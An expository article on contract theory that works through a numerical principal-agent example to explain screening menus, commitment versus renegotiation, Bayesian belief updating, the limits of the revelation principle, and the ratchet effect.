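# Renegotiating incentive contracts as a principal learns agents' types

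## Hidden types, screening menus and three degrees of commitment

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies agreements between parties who have different information. It includes the renegotiation of incentive contracts, in which one party learns something about the other after signing and both may then want to change the terms. This happens between firms and their suppliers, employers and workers, and governments and the utilities they regulate. *The Economics of Contracts* (Salanie, 2005) traces the field to the 1970s, when several economists turned from models of the whole economy to small models with a few parties, often just two, one of whom has private information.

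Consider a buyer who will deal twice with the same supplier. The supplier knows his unit cost, and the buyer does not. She can offer first-round terms that lead low-cost and high-cost suppliers to make different choices, which tells her his cost before the second round begins. The terms she wrote before learning it may then look wasteful to both of them. Letting them rewrite the deal may do harm even though neither has to accept a change, because a supplier who expects new terms may choose differently in the first round.

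### The one-round problem

The principal designs and offers the contract, and the agent performs it, though Salanie warns that the labels do not imply that one works for the other. They describe a simplified form of bargaining in which the principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and the agent can only accept or refuse. In practice a refusal usually leads to another offer, which the model leaves out. The agent's type is his private characteristic, here his cost per unit. The principal does not know the type, but she attaches a probability to each possibility (her prior), and the agent knows these probabilities.

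We use one numerical example throughout. The principal values q units at 10q − q²/2, so once she has q units, one more is worth about 10 − q to her. The agent is equally likely to be a low-cost type, with a unit cost of 2, or a high-cost type, with a unit cost of 4. He earns the payment minus his costs, or zero if he refuses the contract. A court can verify both the quantity and the payment. Apart from the numbers, this is the basic model in Laffont and Martimort's *The Theory of Incentives I* (2001).

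If the principal knew the cost, she would buy until the last unit was worth what it cost to make, which means 8 units from the low-cost type and 6 from the high-cost type. She would pay 16 for the 8 units and 24 for the 6, just covering the agent's costs. The 8 units are worth 48 to her, so she gains 32, and the 6 units are worth 42, so she gains 18. Her average gain is 25.

These two contracts fail once the cost is hidden. The low-cost type earns nothing by delivering 8 units for 16. If he delivers 6 units for 24, his costs are only 12 and he keeps 12. Both types therefore pick the smaller order, and the principal gets 18 whichever type she faces.

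To do better she needs a screening menu, a set of contracts designed so that each type picks a different one. Write Q and T for the quantity and payment meant for the low-cost type, and q and t for those meant for the high-cost type. The menu has to meet two kinds of condition:

- Participation constraints: each type earns at least what he would get by refusing. So T − 2Q ≥ 0 and t − 4q ≥ 0.
- Incentive constraints: each type earns at least as much from his own contract as from the other one. So T − 2Q ≥ t − 2q and t − 4q ≥ T − 4Q.

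Adding the two incentive constraints gives Q ≥ q, so no workable menu has the high-cost type delivering more than the low-cost type.

Only two of the four conditions cost the principal anything. She pays the high-cost type exactly his costs, 4q, because he would accept that and paying more would gain her nothing. The low-cost type could take the same contract, produce the q units at 2 each, and keep 2q, so his own contract must leave him at least 2q. This 2q is his information rent, the payment above cost that an agent earns because he could pass for a less efficient type. The other two conditions then hold automatically, because the low-cost agent's rent makes him willing to participate and the high-cost agent would lose money on the larger order.

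The principal's expected payoff is now

½(8Q − Q²/2 − 2q) + ½(6q − q²/2).

The best Q is 8, the same as with known costs. The best q is 4, down from 6. The menu is 8 units for 24 or 4 units for 16. A low-cost agent earns 8 from either contract. Theorists assume that he takes the one meant for him, and Laffont and Martimort note that a tiny bonus would break the tie. A high-cost agent earns zero on the 4-unit contract and would lose 8 on the 8-unit one. The principal nets 24 from the low-cost type and 16 from the high-cost type, or 20 on average.

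The table shows what happens as she cuts the high-cost type's order while holding the low-cost type's at 8.

| Units from the high-cost type | Rent of the low-cost type | Surplus from trade with the high-cost type | Principal's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 18 | 19 |
| 5 | 10 | 17.5 | 19.75 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | 6 | 13.5 | 19.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

Cutting the high-cost type's order from 6 units to 5 loses very little surplus, because the sixth unit was worth barely more than it cost. The cut also reduces the low-cost type's rent by 2. Each further cut loses more surplus and saves the same 2, and below 4 units the loss exceeds the saving. Cutting the low-cost type's order would lose surplus without reducing anyone's rent, because no agent wants to pass for a low-cost one.

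The menu also beats two simpler offers. The best single contract that both types accept is 6 units for 24, which gives the principal 18. Dealing only with the low-cost type, at 8 units for 16, gives her 16 on average. Laffont and Martimort prove that with two types, no more elaborate scheme does better for the principal than the best menu of two contracts.

The more likely she thinks it is that the agent is the low-cost type, the more she cuts the high-cost type's order. If ν is the probability of the low-cost type, the last unit she buys from the high-cost type should be worth his unit cost plus ν/(1 − ν) times the difference between the two costs. In the example, this means 10 − q = 4 + 2ν/(1 − ν). She would order 5 units from the high-cost type if ν is one third, 4 if it is one half, and 2 if it is two thirds. At three quarters or above, she would buy nothing from him. Anything that changes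 her beliefs between rounds therefore changes the menu she would like to offer.

The rent also depends on when the parties sign. Suppose the agent signs before he learns his cost and does not mind risk. The principal can then order the efficient quantities, 8 and 6, and set the payments so that the agent gains 6 if his cost turns out low and loses 6 if it turns out high. He breaks even on average, and she gets the full 25. But an agent who discovers a high cost would want to walk away, and Laffont and Martimort show that if no court will hold him to the loss, the principal has to use the menu above. From here on, the agent knows his cost before he signs.

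### Three regimes

Suppose now that the relationship runs for two equal rounds, with the same agent, the same cost and no discounting. How well the principal can do depends on what she can promise about the second round. Three cases are studied in the literature.

- Full commitment: the parties sign a long-term contract for both rounds, and nobody can ever change it, even if both of them wish to.
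- Renegotiation: the parties sign a long-term contract, and may later replace it with a new one that both accept. If either refuses, the old contract stands.
- Short-term contracting: each contract covers one round. The principal is free to offer anything in the next, and the agent is free to turn it down.

Laffont and Martimort define renegotiation as a voluntary act that should benefit both sides, unlike a breach, which can hurt one of them. The difference matters most to an agent who has revealed that his costs are low. Under a long-term contract open to renegotiation, he keeps the rent he was promised because he can refuse any offer that would take it away. Short-term contracts don't give him this protection, so the principal can offer to cover only his costs in the second round.

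Full commitment is the hardest of the three to find in practice, because judges would have to enforce a contract that neither party wants any longer. Dewatripont and Maskin observe in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* (1990) that courts do not typically interfere when both sides agree to replace an old contract with a new one. The parties cannot easily rule out renegotiation in the contract itself either. According to Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz in *Self-Revealing Renegotiation* (2026), courts generally refuse to enforce clauses that forbid renegotiation, on the ground that they violate freedom of contract. Their leading example is *Beatty v. Guggenheim Exploration Co.*, a 1919 New York case in which Justice Cardozo set aside such a clause: "Those who make a contract, may unmake it." Laffont and Martimort describe the ability to commit not to renegotiate as an extreme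 assumption about the perfection of the judicial system.

The same courts do enforce contracts against a party who tries to escape alone, so renegotiation is the natural way to describe long-term dealings between private firms. Baron (1991), in *Information, Incentives, and Commitment in Regulatory Mechanisms*, contrasts private parties with regulators. Private parties can rely on a long-term contract as long as its terms depend on things that both can observe and a court can verify. Regulators are less able to commit, because one government cannot bind the next and the members of a regulatory commission change with elections and appointments. When a commission revises its policy, the courts mostly check whether it followed the right procedure, not the substance of the revision.

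Baron gives cases from American utility regulation. A New Mexico scheme that indexed a utility's rates to its cost of service ended for political reasons. Federal law limited automatic adjustment clauses for electric utilities to four years, with a review at least every two, so legislators had deliberately kept the question open. In an intermediate case, the New York commission reached fixed-term agreements with the New York Telephone Company. Baron reads these as attempts at credible commitment for the length of each agreement. A firm under such an agreement still has to consider how the regulator will use its figures once the agreement expires. The US Constitution also constrains regulators by entitling a regulated firm to a fair return on its assets, although what counts as fair has varied a good deal between states and over time.

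*The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) also gives changing governments as its simplest justification for short-term contracting. Another justification applies inside private organisations, where some future tasks and technologies are too costly or impossible to describe in advance, so no contract signed today can cover them. If an agent who is good at today's task is likely to be good at tomorrow's, his current performance still gives the principal information she can use when the new task arrives.

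The regime that applies therefore depends partly on law and politics and partly on the work itself. Two papers compare the regimes. *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* (1988) contrasts a sequence of short-term contracts with a long-term contract that the parties cannot commit not to renegotiate. Laffont and Tirole (1990), in *Adverse selection and renegotiation in procurement*, ask whether renegotiated long-term contracts lead to outcomes closer to those of full commitment or to those of short-term contracting.

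### The full-commitment benchmark

Economists measure the other two regimes against full commitment, though it may be unrealistic. Baron and Besanko (1984), in *Regulation and Information in a Continuing Relationship*, analysed a regulator who can commit to a policy for its entire relationship with a firm whose costs are private. If the cost never changes, the regulator's best policy is to offer the one-round menu in every round and ignore whatever the firm's first choice revealed.

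In the example, a low-cost agent who poses as high-cost can do so in both rounds, so his rent is 2 times the high-cost type's total quantity over the two rounds. The principal faces the same trade-off between rent and surplus in each round, so the contract sets the high-cost type's quantity at 4 units both times. The agent chooses once between producing 8 units per round for a total payment of 48 and producing 4 units per round for a total of 32. A low-cost agent earns a rent of 16 over the two rounds and a high-cost agent earns none. The expected rent is therefore 8, the principal's expected payoff is 40, and the expected total surplus is 48. Since neither side minds risk or delay here, only the total payment matters, and the contract can divide it between the rounds in more than one way.

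The principal does best by not using what she learns about the agent's type. Baron explains that the firm starts with the same private information about every future period, so it earns a rent on that information in every period. Suppose the principal announced that she would raise the second-round order to 6 units for any agent who had shown himself to be high-cost. Trade with the high-cost type would then yield 2 more in surplus, but the low-cost type would have more reason to pose as high-cost, and she would have to raise his rent by 4 to keep him honest. Because the two types are equally likely, she would lose overall.

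No other regime can give the principal more than 40. Dewatripont and Maskin give the general reason: parties who can write a complete contract could have included any better renegotiated outcome in the original. This argument applies to the party for whom the contract was designed, judged at signing. It does not show that renegotiation hurts the agent or lowers total surplus. Total surplus under full commitment is itself 2 short of the 50 that the two rounds would yield with known costs, entirely because the principal orders so little from the high-cost type. Even in the second round, when she knows his type, she buys only 4 units, although both of them could gain from a larger order.

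When later offers can respond to earlier choices, each party's best plan depends on the other's, so the usual approach is to look for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each party's plan is optimal at every stage, given the other's plan and current beliefs. The principal derives her beliefs from her prior and the agent's plan, using Bayes' rule wherever it applies.

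## How the principal updates beliefs from the agent's choices

In a single round, a low-cost agent has no reason to avoid the contract meant for him. If there is a second round, he may sometimes prefer to pass for a high-cost agent. The principal then has to judge how strongly the agent's choice indicates his type.

### Bayes' rule for a contract choice

Call the contract meant for the high-cost type the high-cost contract, and the other one the low-cost contract. Suppose that a high-cost agent always takes the high-cost contract and that a low-cost agent takes it with probability x. If ν is the prior probability of the low-cost type, the chance of meeting a low-cost agent who takes the high-cost contract is νx, and the chance of meeting a high-cost agent who takes it is 1 − ν. The principal's posterior probability of the low-cost type is the first as a share of the total:

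νx / (νx + 1 − ν).

The rule is simpler in terms of odds, the probability of the low-cost type divided by the probability of the high-cost type. Each time the agent takes the high-cost contract, the principal multiplies the odds by that round's x. With even prior odds and x = 1/2 in every round, the odds run 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, and the probability of the low-cost type runs 1/2, 1/3, 1/5, 1/9. If the agent takes the low-cost contract, that probability jumps to 1, because only low-cost agents take it.

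If the principal is dealing with one of many suppliers, x can be the share of low-cost suppliers who take the high-cost contract, so no individual supplier has to choose at random. A rational agent randomises only if both contracts leave him equally well off, counting what he expects in later rounds.

The table starts from even odds and shows what the principal believes after seeing the agent choose the high-cost contract. It also shows what follows if she can then offer a new one-round menu.

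| x | Chance that the agent takes the high-cost contract | Posterior probability of the low-cost type | Next order from the high-cost type | Next-round rent of a low-cost agent who hid his type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| 1/4 | 5/8 | 1/5 | 5.5 | 11 |
| 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/3 | 5 | 10 |
| 3/4 | 7/8 | 3/7 | 4.5 | 9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 4 | 8 |

In the top row, the types separate fully, so the principal learns the agent's type from one observation. In the bottom row, both types pool on the same contract and she learns nothing. In the rows between, the types pool partly, so she becomes more confident that the agent is high-cost but not certain.

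In every row, the principal's possible posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, average to her prior. At x = 1/2, she has a 3/4 chance of ending at 1/3 and a 1/4 chance of ending at 1, which averages to 1/2. Economists call this condition Bayes' plausibility. Her choice of menu can affect how far her estimate is likely to move, but she cannot expect it to rise or fall on average.

### Why the same choice can mean different things

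The principal does not observe x, the probability that a low-cost agent takes the 4-unit contract, so she has to infer it from what the agent stands to gain. Taking that contract proves high cost if x is 0 and is no evidence of it if x is 1. In Laffont and Tirole's 1988 model, the regulator derives her posterior from her prior, the payment scheme she offered, the firm's strategy and the cost she observed.

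A principal who misjudges x earns less. Suppose that every low-cost agent takes the 4-unit contract, but the principal believes that agents choose honestly. She concludes that she faces a high-cost agent and offers 6 units for 24 in the next round, which earns her 18. If she had known that the choice was uninformative, she would have offered the original menu again and earned 20 on average.

What the principal can learn also depends on the menu of contracts she offers. If she offers a single contract that both types accept, she learns nothing. Columbia Business School's *How can economic mechanisms remain effective in a world of constant change?* gives two examples from the economist Laura Doval. A government that charges everyone a flat $100 tax learns very little about incomes. A proportional tax reveals much more, but gives people a reason to hide what they earn. In the second example,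 an online auction uses an algorithm that raises the reserve price, the lowest bid the seller will accept, after high bids. Bidders who understand this bid less, so anyone who takes their past bids at face value will underestimate what the item is worth to them.

The agent's x depends on the terms he expects after each choice, those terms depend on the principal's posterior, and her posterior depends on x. In equilibrium, all three are consistent with one another.

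### Choices that neither type plans to make

Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the observed choice. If neither type makes that choice in equilibrium, the probability is zero and the formula gives 0/0. The theorist then has to specify the principal's belief separately. This is called an off-path belief, because it follows a choice that is off the equilibrium path. Off-path beliefs still affect the outcome, since an agent considering an unexpected choice has to think about how the principal would react.

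Refusing a contract is the standard example of a choice that the principal does not expect in equilibrium. In *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, Doval and Skreta (2018) study a seller with one durable good who deals with the same buyer over two periods. In the equilibrium they construct, every buyer participates in the first period. They specify that the seller would believe anyone who refused had the highest possible valuation, and would charge that much in the second period. The buyer therefore gains nothing by refusing, and the seller can design first-period terms that leave the buyer with the lowest valuation no surplus.

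In the running example with short-term contracting, the equivalent is for the principal to treat anyone who refuses as low-cost. She then offers him 16 for 8 units in the second round, which leaves a low-cost agent no profit. If she instead kept her prior of 1/2, a low-cost agent who refused would earn 8 from the second-round menu, and if she believed he was high-cost, he would earn 12. So the least a low-cost agent will accept over the two rounds is 0, 8 or 12, depending on what the principal believes after a refusal, a belief that is never tested in equilibrium.

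Perfect Bayesian equilibrium doesn't restrict what the principal believes after an agent makes an unexpected choice. She must still offer the terms that are best for her given that belief, so she can't threaten terms that would hurt her as well as the agent. But she can hold a very unfavourable belief about any agent who makes such a choice.

A related problem arises when the principal has wrongly ruled out a type. Laffont and Tirole work out the rent of such an "unexpected type", an agent more efficient than any she still considers possible. He imitates the most efficient type she expects and keeps the difference in cost, which is the 12 in the top row of the table in the running example. Doval and Skreta point out that their version of perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows her to reconsider a type she had ruled out after an unexpected move. Sequential equilibrium, a stricter concept, does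 not allow this.

### Noisy output

Often the principal sees only a result that depends partly on luck, such as a cost figure or a delivery date, and not the agent's choice itself. She then multiplies the odds that the agent is low-cost by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that result from a low-cost agent divided by its probability from a high-cost agent. The factor x is also a likelihood ratio, whose denominator is 1.

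Suppose that low-cost suppliers deliver on time 80% of the time and high-cost suppliers 40% of the time, and that the principal initially assigns probability 1/2 to the low-cost type. A punctual delivery doubles the odds that the supplier is low-cost, which raises the probability to 2/3. If the first delivery is late instead, the odds are multiplied by 0.2/0.6, or 1/3, and the probability falls to 1/4. After two punctual deliveries the probability is 4/5, and after one punctual and one late delivery it is 2/5. Either type can produce any finite record, so the probability never reaches 0 or 1, Bayes' rule always applies, and the principal needs no off-path beliefs about deliveries.

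*Dynamic regulation revisited* (Jeitschko and Withers) applies this to regulators, who set new contracts using past cost figures that do not allow perfect inference. *The simple analytics of information and experimentation in dynamic agency* (Jeitschko, Mirman and Salgueiro, 2002) analyses two rounds of short-term contracts with an agent whose type stays the same. It finds that it is best to separate the types fully when output is random, in contrast to settings without noise. Randomness makes separation less risky for a good agent, because the principal sees only a noisy signal of what he did.

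Jeitschko and colleagues identify two opposing motives in the principal's first contract. She wants to "experiment" by making output more informative, which helps her write the second contract. She also wants to dampen the signal, because an agent with less to fear from being found out needs less pay up front. In the delivery example, if different terms brought the punctuality rates to 60% and 50%, a punctual delivery would raise the probability of the low-cost type only to 0.55, and a late one would lower it only to 0.44. Even so, good agents in their model face rising targets over time.

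### Why the revelation principle fails

When a designer can commit, the revelation principle simplifies her problem. She can reach any outcome that some mechanism achieves by asking the agent for his type and giving him no reason to lie. To do this, she replaces the original mechanism with one that asks for the agent's type and then carries out the plan that type would have followed. A low-cost agent who claims to be high-cost gets what he could have had by copying the high-cost type's plan in the original mechanism. His own plan was at least as good for him, so he gains nothing by lying.

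In the partly pooling case with x = 1/2, the argument has the agent report his type to a machine, which tosses a coin to choose his contract if he answers "low-cost". The first round has the same outcome as before. But if the principal can read his answer, she now knows his type for certain, whereas previously the high-cost contract would have left her belief at 1/3. She will therefore offer different terms in the second round. The agent can foresee this, so telling the truth may no longer be his best choice.

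*Mechanism Design and Non-Cooperative Renegotiation* (Evans and Reiche, 2013) describes the same difficulty when the principal can propose a new mechanism after the agent has sent his message. If the message revealed his type, she would use the new mechanism to extract all the remaining surplus, so he would have a reason to understate his type.

### Reports that need not be truthful

Bester and Strausz (2001) show in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle* that part of the revelation principle still holds for a principal who deals with one agent. She can still use a mechanism in which the agent reports a type, and the truth can still be one of his best reports, but he may not give it every time. The theorist can therefore look for the best contract by choosing its terms and the agent's reporting probabilities together.

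Bester and Strausz (2003), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and Noisy Communication*, return to the example of a principal who can commit to a wage but not to the speed at which she will make the agent work. With their numbers, working at speed y costs a high-cost agent y²/5 and a low-cost agent y²/6. Before wages, the principal gets 10y − y² from a high-cost agent and 10y − y²/4 from a low-cost one. The two types are equally likely. The agent reports a type, which determines his wage, and the principal then picks the speed that maximizes her expected payoff. If p is her posterior probability that the agent is high-cost, that speed is 20/(1 + 3p).

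In this example, the principal does badly if the agent fully reveals his type. Once she knows he is low-cost, she sets the speed at 20, because the wage is already fixed and his extra effort costs her nothing. He foresees this and will not admit to being low-cost for a wage below 67.5. If she could commit to speeds, she would choose 12 for him, and her expected payoff would be about 40.1. Without that commitment, she does better if she remains in some doubt about his type, because she then chooses a slower speed and he accepts a lower wage.

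| How the agent's type reaches the principal | Probability of high cost after the message "low-cost" | Speed she then sets | Her expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both types always report truthfully | 0 | 20 | 26.25 |
| Both types send the same message | 1/2 | 8 | 27.2 |
| A high-cost agent claims to be low-cost half the time | 1/3 | 10 | 27.5 |
| A device turns about a fifth of "high-cost" reports into "low-cost" | 0.17 | 13.3 | 28.7 |

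Bester and Strausz show that the principal can get at most 27.5 when the agent speaks to her directly. She does better if she learns nothing about the agent's type than if she learns it fully, and better still if she learns a little about it.

Their 2001 result has limits. With direct reports, the theorist cannot tell in advance which incentive constraints will matter and has to check every combination. The result also doesn't generally extend to several agents. Evans and Reiche show in *Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle* that it holds if only one agent has private information and the parties can make payments to one another at the outset, but fails if more than one agent does.

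### Choosing how much to learn

In the last row of the table, the agent truthfully reports his type to a device, and the principal sees only the device's output. If the agent is high-cost, the output is "high-cost" about 80% of the time and "low-cost" otherwise. The output for a low-cost agent is always "low-cost."

This improves on direct reports because the agent no longer has to be indifferent between the two messages. At the wages Bester and Strausz derive, a high-cost agent gains about 1 when the device passes on his report correctly and loses about 4 when it does not. He would never send the message that leads to the loss himself, but he accepts the gamble because it breaks even on average. He must be unable to quit after an unlucky draw, so the agent's commitment replaces some of the commitment the principal lacks. The arrangement recovers only about a tenth of the gap between 27.5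 and the 40.1 she could get by committing to speeds.

In the published version of their paper, Doval and Skreta (2022) turn this idea into a general replacement for the revelation principle. The agent privately reports his type to the mechanism, which then sends a message that both parties can see. Doval and Skreta prove that this message can always be a posterior belief, which assigns a probability to each type. The quantities and payments for the round then depend on the announced belief and not directly on the report.

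In the partly pooling case, the mechanism announces "1/3" if the agent reports a high cost. If he reports a low cost, it announces "1/3" or "1" with equal probability. The high-cost contract goes with "1/3" and the low-cost contract with "1". The agent reports truthfully, but the principal ends up with the same beliefs as when he randomised for himself. Since she knows how the mechanism works, the announced number is the probability that Bayes' rule tells her to assign to a low cost.

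The designer must then satisfy three kinds of constraint in each round: the agent must be willing to take part and to tell the truth, and the announced beliefs must average out to the prior. She must also account for her own behavior in the next round, when she will do whatever suits her best given the belief she has reached. Doval and Skreta show that mechanisms of this kind can reproduce any equilibrium outcome of any game in which the principal commits to one round at a time. Their result covers infinitely many rounds and a continuum of types, neither of which the 2001 result covers.

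Under the theorem, the principal therefore chooses how much to learn as part of the contract's design, along with quantity and price. Under full commitment, having each type choose a different contract does her no harm, because she can disregard what she learns. Without full commitment, as Doval and Skreta note in the earlier version, fitting the terms more closely to the agent's type requires her to learn more about him, which affects what she will offer next.

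Doval and Skreta use the seller of a durable good to show how learning less can raise profit. If she posts a price and the buyer doesn't buy, she infers that he values the good at less than the price, and she lowers it. If she instead rations the good, a buyer who is willing to pay gets it only with some probability, and she observes only whether a sale took place. If half of all buyers are willing to pay and rationing turns away half of those, there is a 1/3 chance that a buyer who left without the good was willing to pay. She therefore has less reason to cut the price, though she gives up some early sales. Doval and Skreta show that rationing can earn more than the best posted prices, and its cost is small when the parties are patient.

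The principal's learning is also incomplete in other models. Krishna and Morgan (2008), in *Contracting for information under imperfect commitment*, study a principal who pays an informed agent for advice but keeps the decision for herself. She could get him to reveal everything he knows, but the optimal contract never induces full revelation. In Evans and Reiche's equilibrium, each type of agent randomises over messages that understate his type, so the principal still faces a range of possible types after any message. Her best offer is then the original mechanism again.

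In *Mediated Renegotiation*, Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz (2025) point out that an agent who randomises for himself makes the outcome less efficient, in a model where the hidden information is the agent's effort. They instead use a mechanism with private messages, which they propose to run as a smart contract, a program on a public blockchain, so that nobody has to trust a human mediator. In the Doval and Skreta scheme, too, the principal must be unable to read the agent's report. If she could, she would again know his type, and he would have the same reasons as before to misstate it.

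## Short-term contracts and the ratchet effect

Short-term contracts do not protect the rent of an agent who reveals that his costs are low. Good performance now brings harder terms later, so the agent may hold back to look less able than he is. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

### Piece rates and production targets

Workers and managers knew about the ratchet effect before economists modeled it. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* (Bhaskar, 2014) cites workplace studies from 1931 and 1952 that document "output restriction", in which workers deliberately keep their output down. Workers punished colleagues who produced too much, so a manager could not learn much by comparing them. Laffont and Tirole mention garment workers at Levi's who hid inventories to avoid looking too productive.

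The same thing happened in Soviet planning, where planners raised a factory's later targets if it met or exceeded its current one. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, calls the use of current performance in setting future targets an almost universal feature of economic planning. He models an enterprise that weighs a higher reward today against more ambitious targets later. Suppose a manager earns a bonus of 1 for each unit above target, and each extra unit this year permanently raises the target by half a unit. For each extra unit, the manager gains 1 now and loses 0.5 in every later year, so the gain is gone after two more years. Brahm and Poblete (2025) call the same practice "incentive ratcheting", whether it is applied to goals, piece rates or any other important part of a pay scheme.

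Weitzman's planner follows a fixed rule for revising targets. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole object in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (1983; journal version 1985) that planners rarely commit to such a rule. Their planner sets a scheme for the first year, observes output, and then sets whatever scheme suits her best for the second. Each scheme consists of a lump sum and a bonus per unit, and the firm's productivity is either high or low.

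A low-productivity firm never earns a rent in the second year, so it produces whatever pays best in the first. A high-productivity firm can copy that output, giving up some profit in the first year to earn a rent in the second. It reveals its productivity if the profit it would give up exceeds the rent it would get from a planner convinced that its productivity was low. It copies the low-productivity firm if that profit is less than the rent it would get from a planner who had learned nothing. If the sacrificed profit lies between these two rents, it randomises between revealing and copying.

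If costs are quadratic, a larger bonus makes it more expensive for the firm to hold back output. The planner can therefore learn more about the firm's type by paying a higher bonus than she would if there were only one year, but this may be very costly. If one type is twice as productive as the other and the two years count equally, full separation requires a bonus about 41% higher than the value of a unit to the planner, net of the cost of raising public money.

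### Why a continuum of types cannot separate

Laffont and Tirole's 1988 model allows any payment scheme and a continuous range of types. A firm carries out one project in each of two rounds. The project costs β − e, where β measures the firm's inefficiency and e is the effort its manager puts into reducing the cost. The regulator observes the cost but not β or e. She reimburses the cost and adds a payment that depends on it. In a single round, under a common assumption about the distribution of β, her best scheme leads each type to choose a different cost level. Laffont and Tirole prove that no first-round scheme can do this when there are two rounds of short-term contracts.

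If some scheme did separate all the types, the regulator would know each firm's β after the first round and would leave it no rent in the second. Suppose a firm instead produces at the cost level meant for a type that is less efficient by a small amount d. Its first-round loss is only proportional to d², because its payoff is nearly flat around its best choice. In the second round, the regulator sets terms for the less efficient type, and the manager can meet them with d less effort. His marginal disutility of effort under the efficient contract is 1, so he gains about d, or δd with a discount factor of δ. If imitating a type one unit away would mean a first-round loss of 1, imitating a type a tenth of a unit away means a loss of about 0.01, while the later gain is about 0.1 before discounting.

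The regulator could discourage this imitation by paying more for low costs, but then every type would gain by posing as a slightly more efficient one. The firm would lose nothing later by overstating its efficiency, because it can refuse a second contract whose terms it cannot meet profitably.

Let g be the rate at which a firm's first-round payoff changes as it begins to imitate less efficient types. The firm refrains from imitating a slightly more efficient type only if g ≥ 0, and from imitating a slightly less efficient one only if g + δ ≤ 0. No value of g satisfies both conditions if the second round matters at all (δ > 0). Laffont and Tirole note that the exit option distinguishes their model from standard signalling models, in which full separation is possible.

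They then look at partition equilibria, in which the types divide into intervals and all the types in an interval choose the same cost. If the manager's disutility of effort is αe²/2, any two of these cost levels must be at least δ/α apart. Efficient effort is 1/α, so if the two rounds count equally (δ = 1), the cost levels must differ by at least the entire saving from efficient effort.

This gap also explains their result for small uncertainty. If the regulator already knows β almost exactly, she can come close to what she would achieve with full information by setting a single cost target for all types. If she uses two targets a fixed distance apart, at least one must be far from efficient, and she does worse than with a single target unless very few firms choose the inefficient one. If there were only one round, she would still separate the types, however small her uncertainty.

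The regulator prefers complete pooling to a partition, but Laffont and Tirole did not prove that pooling is her best choice overall. Their theorem leaves open a complicated alternative in which types switch infinitely often between two cost levels as efficiency rises, and types near opposite ends of the range still choose the same level.

Pooling on one target need not lower managers' average effort. Managers of the most efficient firms reach the target with little effort, but those of the least efficient firms have to work harder than they would under full information. With quadratic disutility of effort and evenly spread types, average first-round effort is the same as under full commitment.

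Pooling alone does not show that the principal lacks commitment. *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (2026) describes a setting where only the agent knows whether and when he has discovered something, and where a principal who can commit may still do best to pool.

### Paying two types to separate

The principal can separate the types when there are only a few, but Laffont and Tirole show that the cost levels required grow without limit as the number of types increases. If the two types in the running example separate in the first round, the principal offers the known-cost contracts in the second, 8 units for 16 to the low-cost agent or 6 units for 24 to the high-cost agent. A low-cost agent who had hidden his type would get the 6-unit contract and make a profit of 12.

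To get the low-cost agent to reveal his type, the principal must pay him that 12 in the first round, in addition to the usual rent of 2q. With the one-round quantities of 8 and 4 units, he receives 16 + 8 + 12 = 36. The high-cost agent is now tempted to take this contract himself. He can deliver the 8 units at a cost of 32, keep 4, and turn down the second-round offer, since accepting it would lose him 16. Theorists call this taking the money and running.

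The two incentive constraints for the first round are now

T − 2Q ≥ t − 2q + 12 and t − 4q ≥ T − 4Q.

Adding them gives Q ≥ q + 6. The two orders must therefore differ by at least 6 units, just as the cost levels in a partition equilibrium must be a minimum distance apart. If the principal sets the orders exactly 6 units apart, her expected first-round payoff is ½(18 + 6q − q²), which is highest at q = 3. Her menu is then 9 units for 36 or 3 units for 12.

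A low-cost agent earns 18 from the larger order and the same from the smaller one, 6 now and 12 later. A high-cost agent earns nothing from either. The ninth unit is worth 1.5 to the principal and costs the low-cost agent 2 to make. She buys it anyway because a high-cost agent would have to spend 4 to make it, so he finds the larger order less attractive.

The principal earns 13.5 from either type in the first round. In the second round she knows the type and earns 25 on average, so her total is 38.5. The table compares this with first-round pooling, with an intermediate case in which half of the low-cost agents hide their type, and with full commitment.

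| Arrangement | First-round menu | Principal's payoff over two rounds | Low-cost agent's rent | Expected total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, types separate | 9 units for 36 or 3 for 12 | 38.5 | 18 | 47.5 |
| Short-term, half of low-cost agents hide | 9.75 units for 39 or 4.75 for 19 | 37.9 | 19.5 | 47.7 |
| Short-term, types pool | 6 units for 24 | 38 | 20 | 48 |
| Full commitment | 8 units for 24 or 4 for 16 | 40 | 16 | 48 |

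The principal slightly prefers separation to pooling, even though separation lowers total surplus. Compared with full commitment, she loses 1.5 and the low-cost agent gains 2. The high-cost agent earns nothing in any of the four cases.

The short-term figures cover only equilibria in which the high-cost agent does not randomise. In their own two-type model, Laffont and Tirole found equilibria in which both types randomise between the same two cost levels, and they could find the best scheme only numerically. The principal in the example might therefore be able to get more than 38.5.

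She could also refuse to deal with the high-cost type in the first round, which Freixas and colleagues call a strongly selective scheme. An agent who turned down her first offer would look high-cost and would get 6 units for 24 in the second round. She would have to pay a low-cost agent 28 for 8 units to stop him from waiting, and would earn only 35 in total.

The required gap between the first-round orders also depends on how patient the parties are. If both discount the second round by a factor δ, the low-cost agent's future rent is worth 12δ to him, and the orders need to be at least 6δ apart. The one-round quantities of 8 and 4 are far enough apart if δ is at most two thirds. Above that, the principal has to distort the first-round orders further to deter the high-cost agent from taking the low-cost agent's first-round contract.

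### Many rounds

More rounds make separation harder because the future rent the principal must pay in advance grows, while a high-cost agent can still leave after a single round. If the running example continued indefinitely with a discount factor of 0.9, the low-cost agent's future rent would be worth 12 × 0.9/0.1 = 108, so the two orders in the separating round would have to be 54 units apart. The principal has no use for more than 10 units per round. If 10 is also the most an agent can produce, she cannot separate the types and keep both once the discount factor exceeds 0.625.

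Gerardi and Maestri (2020), in *Dynamic contracting with limited commitment and the ratchet effect*, study an employer and a worker who may deal with each other forever. The employer offers one-round contracts, and a worker who rejects all of them leaves for good. If the parties are impatient enough, there is an equilibrium in which the employer learns the worker's type within a limited number of rounds, either by letting high-cost workers leave or by having low-cost workers reveal themselves with some probability in each round.

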